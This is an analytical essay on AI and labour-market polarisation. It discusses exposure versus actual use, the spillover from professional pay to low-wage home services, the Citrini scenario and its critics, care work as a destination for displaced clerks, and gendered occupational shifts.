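Massenkoff and McCrory give an example of the gap between what AI can do and what it is used for. Eloundou and colleagues rate the task of authorising drug refills and informing pharmacies as fully exposed. Massenkoff and McCrory agree that a language model could speed it up, but they had not observed Claude doing it. They suggest that laws, software requirements and the need for human checks can delay the use of AI. In computing and mathematical jobs, Claude covered 33 per cent of tasks, compared with a theoretical 94 per cent.

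Licensing can stop AI from replacing a professional even where AI does the work better. A hospital cannot give a prescribing licence to a program just because it scored well on difficult cases. Legislators could change the rules, but doctors would probably resist, as the American Medical Association did when nurse practitioners took over some of their work.

Liability gives organisations a reason to keep a person in charge. If a patient dies after a wrong diagnosis, the family and the hospital's insurer will want to know who made the decision. Dwan-O'Reilly lists low public trust in health and law among the things that can slow adoption. Clients may also want a person for reasons unrelated to accuracy; someone facing prison, for example, may want a lawyer who can feel ashamed of losing.

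These barriers protect the professional's role better than the number of professionals. Suppose ten lawyers at a firm spend 300 hours a week drafting and 100 hours advising clients and appearing in court. AI takes over the drafting, and the lawyers need 60 hours a week to check it. If clients want no more work than before, the firm has 160 hours of work left, enough for four lawyers. The other six lose their jobs, even though a licensed lawyer still approves every document.

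Exposure scores also leave out cost. The ILO's brief points out that automation may not pay where wages are low and the technology is expensive to install. A small firm with one part-time payroll clerk may therefore keep her for years after a large company has automated the same work. A job can also disappear without its tasks being automated. Typewriter mechanics, for example, lost their work when offices replaced typewriters with computers.

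### A payroll clerk, a doctor and a lawyer

The same conditions affect the three occupations very differently:

| Condition | Payroll clerk | Doctor | Lawyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can AI do? | Most of the job | Diagnosis and records, but not physical examination | Much of the research and drafting |
| Does the law reserve the work? | Generally not | Much of it, including prescribing | Some of it, including most court work |
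| Who answers for a mistake? | Mainly the employer | The doctor and often the hospital | The lawyer and the firm |
| When do mistakes appear? | Often by the next payday | Sometimes years later | Sometimes only in a dispute |
| Do people want a human? | Seldom, if the pay is right | Often | Often, when the stakes are high |

The London study puts payroll clerks in the most exposed level. Once AI is connected to the time sheets and payroll system, little prevents an employer from leaving the post unfilled. Software can compare this month's pay with last month's and flag anything odd, so checking takes little work. Staff will also complain quickly if they are underpaid, though perhaps not if they are overpaid. Some disputes will still need a person, but a manager or one remaining clerk could handle them for several offices.

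A doctor's job is much harder to replace, because examinations and treatment still need a person. The doctor also needs time to check AI's advice, and a mistake can stay hidden for years. AI could still reduce the number of doctors a clinic needs, especially where most of the work is interpreting test results. A clinic with a long waiting list, though, may prefer to keep its doctors and treat more patients.

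Lawyers are somewhere between the two. Massenkoff and McCrory list representing clients in court among the tasks AI can't do, but court rules may be as much of an obstacle as the quality of AI's arguments. A lawyer who mostly drafts standard leases is less protected from replacement than one who defends people accused of murder. The client may not care who wrote the lease, and many leases resemble ones in AI's training data.

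For now, AI can replace clerks more completely than it can replace professionals, although it can do much of the work of both. This supports the part of Kinder's prediction about clerical jobs. It does not guarantee that professional employment will keep growing, as polarisation requires, because far fewer professionals could still sign off on all the work.

### How to tell replacement from assistance

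Output per professional can rise whether AI assists professionals or replaces some of them. Suppose ten radiologists read 1,000 scans a week. If AI enables all ten to read 2,000 in total, it has assisted them. If it enables five to read the original 1,000, it has replaced the other five. Output per radiologist doubles in both cases, so the evidence has to cover total hours of professional work as well as the amount of service clients receive.

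If the employment of experienced professionals kept falling while demand for their services held up, that would be strong evidence that AI was replacing them. The evidence would be stronger still if employment fell most where firms had adopted AI for reasons unrelated to their hiring plans, as in Raymond and Dillon's study of programmers. If employment fell only among juniors, AI might be making their seniors more valuable.

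A change in who must approve the work would be another sign. Regulators might let AI prescribe common drugs without a doctor's signature, or insurers might cover legal advice that no lawyer had read. Usage records could show the change earlier if professionals' core tasks moved from assisted to fully automated use. Massenkoff and McCrory's measure already separates these two kinds of use, though it would miss work that moved to another company's AI.

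Unemployment is a slower and less sensitive test. Massenkoff and McCrory estimate that their method could detect a rise in unemployment of about one percentage point among the most exposed workers relative to the unexposed. A doubling from 3 to 6 per cent would be clear, but they had found no significant change by early 2026. This is only modestly reassuring because, in a model they cite by the economists Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb, employment may not respond until AI has reached every task in a job. Professionals could therefore look secure until the last of their tasks became automatable.

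## Whether a low-wage service tier would still grow

If AI reduces what professionals earn, the people who clean their homes and cook their lunches may lose work. In Sassen's model, demand from the top tier creates much of the bottom tier, so the two could shrink together. In Autor and Dorn's model, low-paid service work could still grow, because clerks who lose their jobs move into it. A forecast therefore needs an estimate of how many low-paid jobs depend on high earners' spending.

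### Estimates of the consumption spillover

*Spillovers from High-Skill Consumption to Low-Skill Labor Markets* (Mazzolari and Ragusa, 2013) examines services in the United States that people could perform for themselves, such as cooking, cleaning, repairs and childcare. A surgeon loses more earnings from an hour of housework than a shop assistant does, and so has more reason to pay somebody else to do it. In spending diaries from 2004, households whose head had a postgraduate degree spent 11 per cent of their budget on these home services, compared with 4.5 per cent for households whose head had not finished high school. In 2005 home services employed 25 per cent of the worst-paid tenth of wage earners and only 1.6 per cent of the best-paid tenth.

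Mazzolari and Ragusa then compared 242 metropolitan areas between 1980 and 2005 to see whether home services grew faster where the share of wages going to the best-paid tenth of earners rose more. A simple comparison could mislead, because that share also rises when wages at the bottom fall, and low wages make cleaners cheaper to hire. So they predicted top pay in each city from the jobs its top earners had in 1980 and how pay in those jobs later changed elsewhere. If a city had many bankers and bankers' pay rose in other cities, they would predict a rise in that city's top pay too, regardless of what local cleaners earned.

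Home services grew faster where the top share rose more. An extra 4 percentage point rise in the top share was associated with about 8 per cent more hours of work in home services, or 16 per cent after adjusting for region and for conditions in 1980. Workers without a college education got the extra jobs, and their pay in home services rose relative to their pay in other work. This suggests that demand rose, since a larger supply of cheap labour would have pushed pay down.

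In the 1990s the top tenth's share of American wages rose by 2.9 percentage points, and the share of non-college workers with jobs in home services rose by 1.6 points. Mazzolari and Ragusa calculate that high earners' spending explains about a third of the rise in the home-services share. Their estimate for the 1980s, when the top tenth's wage share hardly changed, is 10 per cent, although their rounded figures give closer to 6 per cent.

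The estimate for the 1990s has a wide margin of error, from no effect to nearly three-quarters of the growth. But the method deals with cause and effect much better than the comparison of British and German cities, which gave the spillover little support. The two sets of results are compatible, because if spending by high earners explains a third of the growth in a decade when their pay rose sharply, other causes explain most of it.

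*Income-driven Labor Market Polarization* (Comin, Danieli and Mestieri, 2020) offers a broader version of the idea, which connects the split in employment with rising incomes in general. If demand for low-paid services depends on the gap between rich and poor, a fall in professional pay caused by AI would directly reduce that demand. If it depends on how well off people are overall, cheaper goods and higher pay for nurses or electricians could make up for what lawyers no longer spend.

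### What a 10 per cent fall in professional pay would do

Mazzolari and Ragusa's figures allow a rough calculation for a hypothetical city with 600,000 workers who did not go to college. It rests on these assumptions:

1. The city's professionals are its best-paid tenth of earners, and they receive 31.5 per cent of all wages, the national figure for 2000.
2. Their pay falls by 10 per cent. None of them loses a job, and nobody else's pay changes.
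3. Home services employ 13.1 per cent of the non-college workers, again the national figure for 2000. That makes 78,600 people.
4. A fall in the top share destroys as many jobs as an equal rise would create.
5. The number of non-college workers and the hours in each job stay the same.
6. The money that professionals lose leaves the city.

Out of every $100 in wages, professionals used to receive $31.50 and now receive $28.35. The total falls to $96.85, so their share drops to 29.3 per cent, or by 2.23 points. Mazzolari and Ragusa's coefficient for non-college workers is 0.185, which gives

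0.185 × 2.23 = 0.41 percentage points

The share of non-college workers in home services therefore falls from 13.1 to about 12.7 per cent. The city loses roughly 2,500 of these jobs, or 3 per cent, which would undo about a quarter of the growth of the 1990s. The margin of error runs from a gain of 400 jobs to a loss of 5,400. Mazzolari and Ragusa's estimates for total hours in home services imply a bigger fall of about 4 to 9 per cent.

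So a moderate pay cut for professionals would hurt the low-wage tier without destroying it. Unemployment among professionals could hurt it more than the same income loss spread across all of them, because an unemployed lawyer has time to cook and look after the children. The fourth assumption is also doubtful, because the coefficient comes mostly from decades in which top pay was rising. When pay falls, a family may keep its nanny through a bad year but cancel its restaurant bookings at once.

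If everybody's pay fell by 10 per cent, the formula would predict no loss because the top share would stay the same, although people would surely eat out less. The formula also leaves out profits, which matter a great deal if AI moves income from salaries to shareholders.

### The end of polarisation in American data

The low-wage tier in the United States had stopped growing before AI could have divided the labour market in this way. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) sorted occupations by average pay and tracked each group's share of employment. Between 2000 and 2010, the top and bottom groups gained strongly while the middle shrank, and this pattern continued more weakly until 2016. From 2016 to 2022, the low-paid and middle-paid groups each lost about 2 percentage points and the high-paid group gained slightly more than 4. Nearly all of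 this shift towards high-paid work, called professionalisation, came before ChatGPT.

Growth in low-paid services had stalled even earlier, in the early 2010s. Deming and his colleagues looked at food service, cleaning, security, personal care and health support, which includes home health aides. By 2024 only health support had a clearly larger share of employment than 20 years before. The pandemic explains part of this, since restaurants and personal care had only partly recovered, but the stall began a decade before it. Deming and his colleagues put more weight on rising wages for low-paid workers, which made them more expensive to hire.

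The country had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, although total employment had grown by more than 19 million, and their share of jobs fell from 7.5 to 5.7 per cent. An older kind of AI may have contributed. Since the mid-2010s, online retailers have used predictive software to recommend products and decide what to stock. Deming and colleagues call their evidence for this suggestive, which seems right, because online shopping would have taken customers from shops even without the recommendations.

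These figures weaken the case that AI will repeat Autor and Dorn's pattern. Office and administrative support lost 22 per cent of its share of employment between 2012 and 2022, a faster fall than in the decade before, yet low-paid services did not gain share. One possible reason is that jobs were plentiful for much of the period, so fewer people had to settle for the worst ones. In a weaker labour market, low-paid services could again grow as office work declines.

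Deming and colleagues' monthly survey data, which run to April 2024, show a similar pattern. The later Axios figures on office jobs and Bureau of Labor Statistics projections do not break down current jobs by pay, so it is hard to say whether the low-paid share has since begun to rise again.

### Former office workers, care and robots

More people looking for service work would enlarge the low-wage tier mainly where pay can fall. Suppose a town has 1,000 waiters on $15 an hour and 100 former clerks start looking for the same work. If pay drops to $14 and cheaper meals attract enough customers for cafés to hire 40 more waiters, the tier grows by 40 and 60 people are still unemployed. If a minimum wage keeps pay at $15, cafés have no new reason to hire, and the clerks can get jobs only by taking the place of other workers.

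Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, project a much better outcome for manual workers. Their model divides jobs into cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs) and all others. In the most extreme of three scenarios, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. Pay in cognitive jobs ends up 11.5 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, and pay in all other jobs 33.6 per cent higher. In the middle scenario, pay in cognitive jobs ends up 0.3 per cent lower and pay in other jobs 5.9 per cent higher.

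Pay outside the office rises so much because tasks are complements, as in Korinek and Suh's model. When reports and designs become cheap, the physical work that goes with them becomes scarce. The extreme scenario also assumes that displaced office workers are very slow to find jobs in other fields, which leaves nearly 18 per cent of cognitive workers unemployed but protects everybody else from their competition. If they moved quickly into cafés and warehouses, more of them would have work and pay there would rise less.

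The model is too coarse to show what would happen to cleaners. Everyone outside the cognitive group earns the same wage, so dishwashers get the same raise as electricians. Shop assistants, who belong to Sassen's low-wage tier, presumably count as sales workers and so fall into the group that loses. Korinek and colleagues also leave out the possibility that unemployed professionals spend less and so put other people out of work.

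According to Korinek and colleagues, sales and office workers who lose a job take their next one outside cognitive work 28 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for managers and professionals. Clerical job losses would therefore create more competition for low-paid service jobs than the same number of losses among lawyers, though the lawyers' lost spending would reduce demand for those services more.

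Demand for elderly care depends much less on professionals' incomes. The number of frail people will rise in ageing countries whether or not lawyers prosper, and Mazzolari and Ragusa did not count health care among their home services. Care is probably the firmest reason to expect the low-wage tier to survive. But governments that rely heavily on taxing wages would struggle to pay for it if income moved to capital, as it does in the extreme scenario, where labour's share of income falls from 60 to 45 per cent. Some former office workers would also look after their own parents instead of hiring an aide.

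Robots could eventually shrink the tier even if demand is strong. Korinek and colleagues leave out advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030. How soon employers buy robots depends partly on wages. A restaurant has little reason to buy a dishwashing robot while plenty of people apply for the job at $14 an hour, but it might buy one if the wage rose by a third. The stall in low-paid services after 2010 may be a mild precedent, since Deming and colleagues suggest that rising labour costs can encourage automation such as self-service checkouts. The more AI raises manual workers' wages, therefore, the more reason employers will have to replace them.

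### The Citrini scenario

In *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (February 2026), the investment research firm Citrini Research imagines most of the unfavourable forces arriving together. The paper is written as a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2 per cent and share prices have fallen by 38 per cent. Citrini calls it a scenario and not a prediction, but software and finance shares fell after it was published.

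In this scenario, low-wage service workers face more competition for jobs and less demand for their work. Professionals who lose their jobs compete for service work. A product manager who earned $180,000 at the software company Salesforce ends up driving for Uber for $45,000, and a few hundred thousand people like her push down the pay of existing drivers and other service workers. Driverless vehicles then start to take the driving jobs as well. Citrini Research estimates that the best-paid tenth of Americans account for more than half of all consumer spending, so when they cut back, restaurants and builders lose business and the consumption spillover runs in reverse.

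Citrini Research's memo has a key figure that looks too high, a 3 to 4 per cent drop in discretionary spending when white-collar employment falls by 2 per cent. It also attributes about 75 per cent of that spending to white-collar workers, so if 2 per cent of them lost their jobs and stopped all discretionary spending, the total would fall by 1.5 per cent (0.02 × 75). To reach 3 or 4 per cent, the people who lose their jobs must be unusually big spenders, or those who keep their jobs must become worried and save more. The memo includes both effects, and both are plausible in a panic, but they make the result depend on how worried employed people become.

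Economists objected mainly to the idea that total demand would collapse. The Noahpinion post *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* criticises the memo for having no explicit model of the economy, so readers cannot see which assumptions cause the crash. Frank Flight of the trading firm Citadel Securities replied that cheaper production lowers prices, which lets people buy more, and that firms reinvest their profits, pay them out or lose them in tax. As Lichtenberg (2026) summarises the reply in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, the crash requires labour income to collapse while the owners of capital spend nothing.

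Income that shifts from workers to the owners of AI would probably stay in the economy, but cleaners and waiters depend on what those owners buy. A lawyer on $200,000 may spend a tenth of it on restaurants and childcare. If that salary goes to an AI company that buys more chips, it supports engineers and electricians instead. Lichtenberg describes the worry that the economy could repeat the "Engels' pause" of early industrial Britain, when output per person grew but wages stagnated. Demand for low-paid services could then stay weak for years, even without a crash.

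Krishna Guha of the investment bank Evercore thought the scenario needed "extreme and improbable conditions", as Claims Journal (2026) reports. Landymore's *If AI Causes an Office Job Wipeout, It'll Cause Huge Problems* also quotes him dividing manual workers into two groups. People with a distinct skill would complement AI and see large relative pay gains. Others would suffer from competition with former office workers or from the loss of white-collar customers. Guha gives no examples, but a plumber seems to belong in the first group and a waiter in the second. If so, the low-wage tier would mostly miss the gains that Korinek and colleagues forecast for manual workers as a whole.

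The economist Raghuram Rajan thinks the outcome depends on competition between AI companies. Chicago Booth's *Are We Facing an AI Nightmare?*, which he wrote with Akhil Rajan, describes two cases. If a few companies charge high prices for AI, firms still buy it and shed staff, who then compete for jobs as gardeners, waiters and shop assistants and drive down pay. If AI models are similar and therefore cheap, the firms that use them can cut their own prices and expand, and jobs appear elsewhere. Raghuram Rajan thinks current trends favour the second case.

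The disagreement is partly about speed. The finance economist Anil Kashyap, quoted in Kent Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, thinks large organisations could not react nearly as fast as the memo assumes. Slower change would give people close to retirement time to retire, and others time to retrain before they had to compete for the worst-paid jobs. The memo puts its recession and financial crash in 2027, so the mild American unemployment figures of 2026 do not refute it, but it is still unconvincing as a forecast for the whole economy. Its account of how trouble among high earners reaches low-paid workers is more convincing, because Mazzolari and Ragusa found the same link in cities, though a much weaker one.

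### Where the gains would be spent

Cleaning and cooking have to happen near the customer, so it also matters where the people who gain from AI live. *The Reverse Big Push* (Banerjee and Wang, 2026) models a region whose law offices and design studios can either keep their specialists or let AI take over much of their work. Specialists spend their salaries locally, which helps keep other local firms in business, while fees for AI go to a company elsewhere.

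A firm's best choice then depends on what the others do. Suppose a design studio with a full team keeps 80 cents of each dollar of sales after paying for AI, while an automated studio keeps 60 cents but saves $100,000 in salaries. The team pays for itself only if sales exceed $500,000. If every firm in town keeps its staff and those workers' spending holds the studio's sales at $600,000, the studio should keep its team. If every firm automates and the studio's sales drop to $400,000, the studio should automate too. Rehiring alone would lower its earnings, even though every firm would earn more if all of them had kept their staff.

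Banerjee and Wang find that this trap can exist even when local residents own the firms, because the fees leave town either way. A related model, *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), indicates that the loss of demand shrinks but does not disappear when wages adjust or when owners spend more of their profits. Neither result shows how many waiters would lose their jobs. The workers in Banerjee and Wang's model are specialists, and the services include law and accounting. But if they are right about the fees, a city with many AI users could lose restaurant jobs while the city where the AI company's staff and shareholders live gains them.

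Cheaper AI could also enlarge the bottom tier by making a country richer. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026) models developing economies. In one of its simulations, a fall in the price of AI raises employment in registered firms and increases incomes, so people buy more local services and informal work grows too. This happens when consumers switch easily between what registered and informal businesses sell. Low-paid services can therefore expand in a boom as well as in a slump, with very different consequences for the workers.

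### Low-paid work in AI supply chains

The producer services Sassen studied employed low-paid workers directly, and their professionals' spending supported other low-paid jobs. AI companies also rely on low-paid workers, but much of the work is done elsewhere. People label images, rank a model's answers and write examples for it to learn from. Content moderators read or watch violent and abusive material so that companies can filter it out. AI companies have often hired these workers through contractors in countries such as Kenya, where wages are far lower than in California.

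Data labelling resembles the low-wage work Sassen found when she looked at everyone who contributes to a bond issue. It is easy to overlook, and the rich company that needs the workers hires them through contractors. But data labellers, unlike office cleaners, can work anywhere with a computer and a connection, so data labelling can grow enormously without adding to the low-wage tier of San Francisco or London. It is also less secure than cleaning, because AI can increasingly label data and check answers itself, and some of the remaining work calls for doctors or programmers, who cost more.

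Data centres create local jobs, mostly while they are being built. Citadel Securities points to a boom in construction hiring around them, but many building trades pay too well to belong to the low-wage tier. A finished data centre needs fairly few guards, cleaners and technicians. Citrini Research imagines a single cluster of chips in North Dakota producing what 10,000 office workers in Manhattan used to. If 30 to 50 per cent of workers in leading sectors were low-paid, as Sassen estimated, 10,000 better-paid staff would have had roughly 4,300 to 10,000 low-paid colleagues, far more than any data centre employs.

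The largest measured increase in low-paid work linked to AI is in warehouses and delivery. Deming and colleagues report that the number of American stockers and order fillers rose from 1.8 million to more than 2.8 million between 2013 and 2023, an increase larger than the loss of retail sales jobs over the same decade. The number of light delivery drivers grew by 29 per cent, twice as fast as total employment. They link both increases to online retailers that use AI to manage stock and sales, though the retailers would have needed warehouses and vans anyway. These jobs depend less on professionals' pay than nannies' jobs do, because they serve customers at every income level. However, driverless vans and warehouse robots threaten them more directly.

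## Who would fill the low-wage tier

After 1980 computers took over much of the office work that women did, but American women as a group moved into professional work faster than men. Sassen's model might suggest that the women who lost office work ended up in cleaning, care and catering, but only some did.

### Where women and men went after 1980

Cortés, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *Automation and Gender*, studied American employment from 1980 to 2017. They judged how easily computers could take over an occupation with an index from Autor and Dorn:

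RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

RTI stands for routine task intensity, and R, M and A are scores for an occupation's routine, manual and abstract work. With invented scores of 8, 1 and 2, a filing clerk has an RTI of ln(4), or about 1.4. A nurse with scores of 4, 4 and 5 has an RTI of about −1.6.

In 1980, 44 per cent of women but 26 per cent of men worked in the most routine third of occupations. Over the next four decades, women left routine work faster than men and were more likely to enter professional and technical jobs, while a larger proportion of men moved towards low-skilled services.

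Computers displaced some women from clerical work, but others probably left for something better. Barriers to the professions were falling, and women's clerical employment shrank by more than the routine content of the work would predict. To isolate the effect of automation, Cortés and colleagues used Autor and Dorn's method of comparing local labour markets by their share of routine work. Where that share was higher, women left clerical and sales jobs and men left factory and craft jobs. The resulting move into professional and technical work was almost twice as large for women as for men. Men were more likely to go into transport and construction. Some women and men left the labour force.

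Other studies broadly agree. Tuzemen and Willis (2013) found that women shifted markedly towards high-skill jobs, while men moved more evenly towards both high- and low-skill jobs. In *The "End of Men" and Rise of Women*, Cortes, Jaimovich and Siu found that even among graduates, men became less likely after 1980 to have well-paid cognitive jobs, while women became more likely to. They attribute part of this to a growing need for social skills in such jobs.

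Men who went into lorry driving or construction did not necessarily move down, because these jobs take less schooling than many others but can pay as well as factory work. The figures also compare groups of workers in different years, so they do not show that women who lost secretarial jobs moved into professional ones. In many families, a secretary's daughter probably went to college instead of becoming a secretary. Cortés and colleagues found changes both within and between generations, and college completion among people aged 25 to 34 rose most in areas with a lot of routine work, especially among women. In *Non-college Occupations, Workplace Routinization, and the Gender Gap in College Enrollment*, Chuan and Zhang (2023) argue that automation destroyed more of the jobs open to women without degrees than of those open to similar men, which gave women a stronger reason to enrol.

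The 2026 conference paper *Where Have the Middle-Wage Workers Gone?* follows the same people over time, and its findings are less encouraging. It uses the 1979 National Longitudinal Survey of Youth, whose members were born between 1957 and 1964, and sorts their working lives up to 2018 into seven typical paths. Women were overrepresented in three of them: routine clerical work, non-routine service work, and long periods without a job. Men more often had stable careers in routine manual work or in non-routine cognitive jobs, such as the professions. Education also affected which path people followed. Race had a direct effect among men, and an effect in combination with marriage and family circumstances among women.

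These results are compatible with the rise in women's professional employment. If the share of women in professional jobs rises from 15 to 30 per cent while men's rises from 25 to 32, women have gained more but are still behind. The people surveyed also reached working age around 1980, so they missed much of the later growth in women's education. Their experience may be the better guide to what happens to a clerk who is already 45 when AI takes over her work.

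Moving into better-paid work has also become harder. Brookings' *Robotization and occupational mobility* (2026) reports that Americans became less likely to change occupation between 2000 and 2015, and that moves to better-paid jobs declined more than moves to worse-paid ones. If AI also restricts entry to the professions, as Kinder fears, the daughters of today's clerks will have fewer ways into well-paid work.

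### How skilled women's careers created service jobs

Women's move into skilled work may itself have enlarged the bottom tier. Sassen argued this from the example of professional households without a "wife". Cerina, Moro and Rendall (2021), in *The Role of Gender in Employment Polarization*, built a similar idea into a model of the whole American economy:

1. Pay for highly educated workers rises.
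2. Highly educated women, many of whom have been working at home without pay, take on more paid work.
3. They buy services to replace what they did at home, such as childcare and cleaning.
4. The firms that sell these services hire mostly less educated workers, including women who had also been at home.
5. The top and bottom shares of employment rise, so the middle share has to fall, even if no machine has replaced a clerk.

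Men were less able to respond in this way. According to VoxEU, educated women spent 51 per cent of their working time on work at home in 1980, compared with 17 per cent for men.

The employment record fits the model fairly well. Cerina and colleagues ranked occupations by their 1980 pay and measured how each pay level's share of hours had changed by 2017. Women accounted for most of the growth at the top and a substantial part at the bottom. Nearly all the growth at the bottom came from services that households could do for themselves. Rendall (2022) adds that married women contributed most of the growth at the top and single women most of it at the bottom, so the women who gained careers and the women who took the service jobs were largely different people.

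The claim about causes depends on simulations. Cerina and colleagues simulated a 36 per cent tax on highly educated women's pay in 2017, roughly the amount it had risen since 1980, and found much smaller growth at both ends of the wage scale. The same tax on men, or on less educated women, did not reduce growth at both ends at once. When they removed the technological change that had favoured educated workers, the bottom of the scale shrank.

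If AI lowered skilled women's pay, the model would predict less demand for nannies and cleaners. The reversal would probably be incomplete, because couples used to having two careers may not return to the division of housework that was common in 1980. The model also suggests that some of the new service workers came from unpaid work at home rather than from lost office jobs, a source of low-paid labour that Autor and Dorn leave out.

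### Clerks with few alternatives

Losing a job to AI does less harm to someone who can easily find another decent one. Manning and Aguirre (2026), in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, measured this "adaptive capacity" for 356 occupations that cover about 96 per cent of American workers. They combined four things:

- **Savings:** the median worker's liquid wealth, without homes, cars or businesses and after unsecured debts.
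- **Skills:** how closely the job's skills match those of other occupations.
- **Location:** how densely jobs are packed into the areas where these workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

The skills measure gives more weight to large and growing occupations:

T = Σ E(1 + g)s / Σ E(1 + g)

For each occupation a worker could move into, E is current employment, g is projected growth and s is the similarity of skills. Suppose a clerk could move into shop work, which has 4 million jobs, no projected growth and a similarity of 0.9, or into care, which has 4 million jobs, 25 per cent projected growth and a similarity of 0.5. Her score, T, is (3.6 + 2.5)/9, or about 0.68. Without the growth in care it would be 0.70, so growth in work unlike her own slightly lowers it.

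Manning and Aguirre put the four measures on a common scale, averaged them with equal weights and ranked the occupations from 0 to 100. They then compared the ranking with Eloundou and colleagues' exposure scores. Among highly exposed occupations, the contrast between clerks and professionals is stark:

| Occupation | AI exposure (%) | Adaptive capacity | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | 59 | 14 | 1.7 million |
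| Payroll and timekeeping clerks | 50 | 15 | 157,000 |
| Office clerks | 50 | 22 | 2.5 million |
| Medical secretaries | 62 | 23 | 831,000 |
| Receptionists | 58 | 30 | 965,000 |
| Web developers | 64 | 97 | 79,000 |
| Financial and investment analysts | 50 | 99 | 341,000 |

*Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) finds that 26.5 million of the 37.1 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI have above-average capacity to adapt. But 6.1 million, or 4.2 per cent of the workforce studied, are in the bottom quarter for that capacity. About 86 per cent of this group, or roughly 5.2 million, are women. The ILO has found more broadly that AI could automate more women's jobs than men's.

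The total depends on the method. Office clerks and the two groups of secretaries make up more than four-fifths of it, while receptionists just miss the cut-off, and including them would add almost a million people. Another version of the study, a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book, covers 300 occupations and gives a total of only 3.3 million people. The finding that clerks are the main vulnerable group is more reliable, because it held under most of the alternative methods that Manning and Aguirre tried.

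None of these figures predicts how many people will lose their jobs. The evidence behind the index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which similar jobs still existed elsewhere. If AI removed secretaries, payroll clerks and receptionists together, the similarity between their jobs would do little to help a secretary find work. Manning and Aguirre also point out that if many clerks moved into childcare, childcare workers could become more vulnerable, even though AI can do little of their work.

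Most vulnerable clerks live outside the cities Sassen studied. Their share of employment is highest in college towns and state capitals, such as Laramie in Wyoming and Springfield in Illinois, although large cities have the most of them. In 90 per cent of urban areas the share is between 3.1 and 5.2 per cent. Brookings finds this even spread somewhat reassuring, since displaced clerks may still find plenty of other jobs nearby.

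### From the office to care work

How much pay a displaced clerk would lose depends a good deal on which office job she had. The table below shows measured pay, with projections in the last column. All the figures are from the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), though its projection for aides is taken from Axios.

| Occupation | Median annual pay, 2025 | Projected change in jobs, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|
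| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | $50,670 | −85,600 |
| Secretaries and administrative assistants (general) | $47,540 | −114,100 |
| Office clerks | $45,010 | −156,200 |
| Receptionists | $38,010 | −16,000 |
| Shop assistants | $35,410 | −14,000 |
| Childcare workers | $34,980 | −19,900 |
| Home health and personal care aides | $34,900 (2024) | +847,300 |

A secretary who became an aide would take a pay cut of about 27 per cent, and a receptionist one of about 8 per cent. Both estimates are slightly too high because the pay figure for aides is a year older. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) advises readers to trust the direction and relative size of its projections more than the exact numbers. By that standard, home care for elderly and disabled people is a much more reliable source of jobs than childcare.

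Aides' hours may matter as much as their wages. The $34,900 figure assumes full-time work all year at $16.78 an hour. But *Direct Care Workers in the United States* (2025), published by PHI, which campaigns for better care jobs, finds that 46 per cent of home care workers are part-time and 48 per cent work full time all year. At 28 hours a week, the same wage brings in about $24,400 a year. About 15 per cent of home care workers live below the federal poverty line.

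Care work also often lacks the regular routine of office work. BLS reports that schedules vary for about two-thirds of personal care aides and that almost none can work from home. BLS's *Home Health and Personal Care Aides* notes that many aides work evenings or weekends and that lifting clients can injure their backs. The risk of injury would be a serious obstacle for some of the many American office workers who are over 55, though 37 per cent of home care workers are also over 55.

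Home care work is easy to enter. Aides usually need a high school diploma and brief training, and BLS expects about 765,800 openings a year, mostly because people leave. Fortune (2025) calls home care one of the few fields where employment has been growing faster for young workers than for older ones, so displaced clerks might have to compete with much younger people for these jobs.

Moving up from aide work to a better-paid job is harder. Nursing assistants earned a median of $39,430 in 2024, not much more than aides. Licensed practical nurses earned $62,340, but they need a qualification beyond high school. A clerk who could afford to study for one might end up better off than she was in the office. Harvard Gazette (2025) reports that training programmes raised displaced workers' earnings, but by less for those who aimed at occupations highly exposed to AI, a finding that favours nursing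 over another desk job.

Clerical work did not always lead to better jobs either. Allison Elias of the University of Virginia's Darden School of Business tells The Irish Times that women who started in clerical jobs rarely moved into management, and that clerical workers still get less help to learn new skills. For many women, the main loss would be a steady wage and predictable hours.

Clerks may also avoid care work. Korinek and colleagues report that, in the past, most sales and office workers who lost a job took their next one in cognitive work too. More would probably have to leave cognitive work if AI reduced office vacancies everywhere, but nobody can yet observe how many.

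### Whether displaced men would follow

Few professional men would become carers soon after losing their jobs. The web developers and analysts in Manning and Aguirre's ranking have savings that let them spend longer looking for work. The men who left factories after 1980 mostly went into transport and construction, so former programmers might also try driving or a trade before care. Driverless vehicles could rule out driving.

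There is no sign so far of a rush of men into personal care work. FRED's *Employed full time*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, shows 192,000 men working full time as personal care aides in 2021, 237,000 in 2024 and 218,000 in 2025. The series does not record their previous jobs, and such small numbers can change a lot from year to year.

Some men make the move when they have few other options. KCUR (2015), a Kansas City radio station, interviewed a man who had lost his job at the baking company Entenmann's and found work cleaning at an assisted living home for half his former pay. He told the station, "you got to do what you got to do". A programmer with a mortgage might feel the same after a year without work. But women already hold 85 per cent of home care jobs, and some clients want a woman to wash and dress them, so care work would probably remain mostly female even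 if professional employment fell moderately.

### Migrant labour and entry rules

If AI pushed clerks into care work, they would start to fill a low-wage tier that Sassen expected migrants to fill. She describes a global labour market for top professionals and another for low-paid workers, while most middle-wage workers, such as clerks, compete within their own country. The low-paid market includes "global care chains", in which a woman goes abroad to look after another family and someone else looks after hers.

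Migrants are still important to the low-wage tier. They make up 33 per cent of American home care workers, compared with 18 per cent of the whole labour force, according to PHI. More than half of the migrants in home care have become citizens, so tighter entry rules would not affect their right to work. The non-citizens, who make up 14 per cent of all home care workers, include permanent residents, refugees, people with temporary protection and people without legal status.

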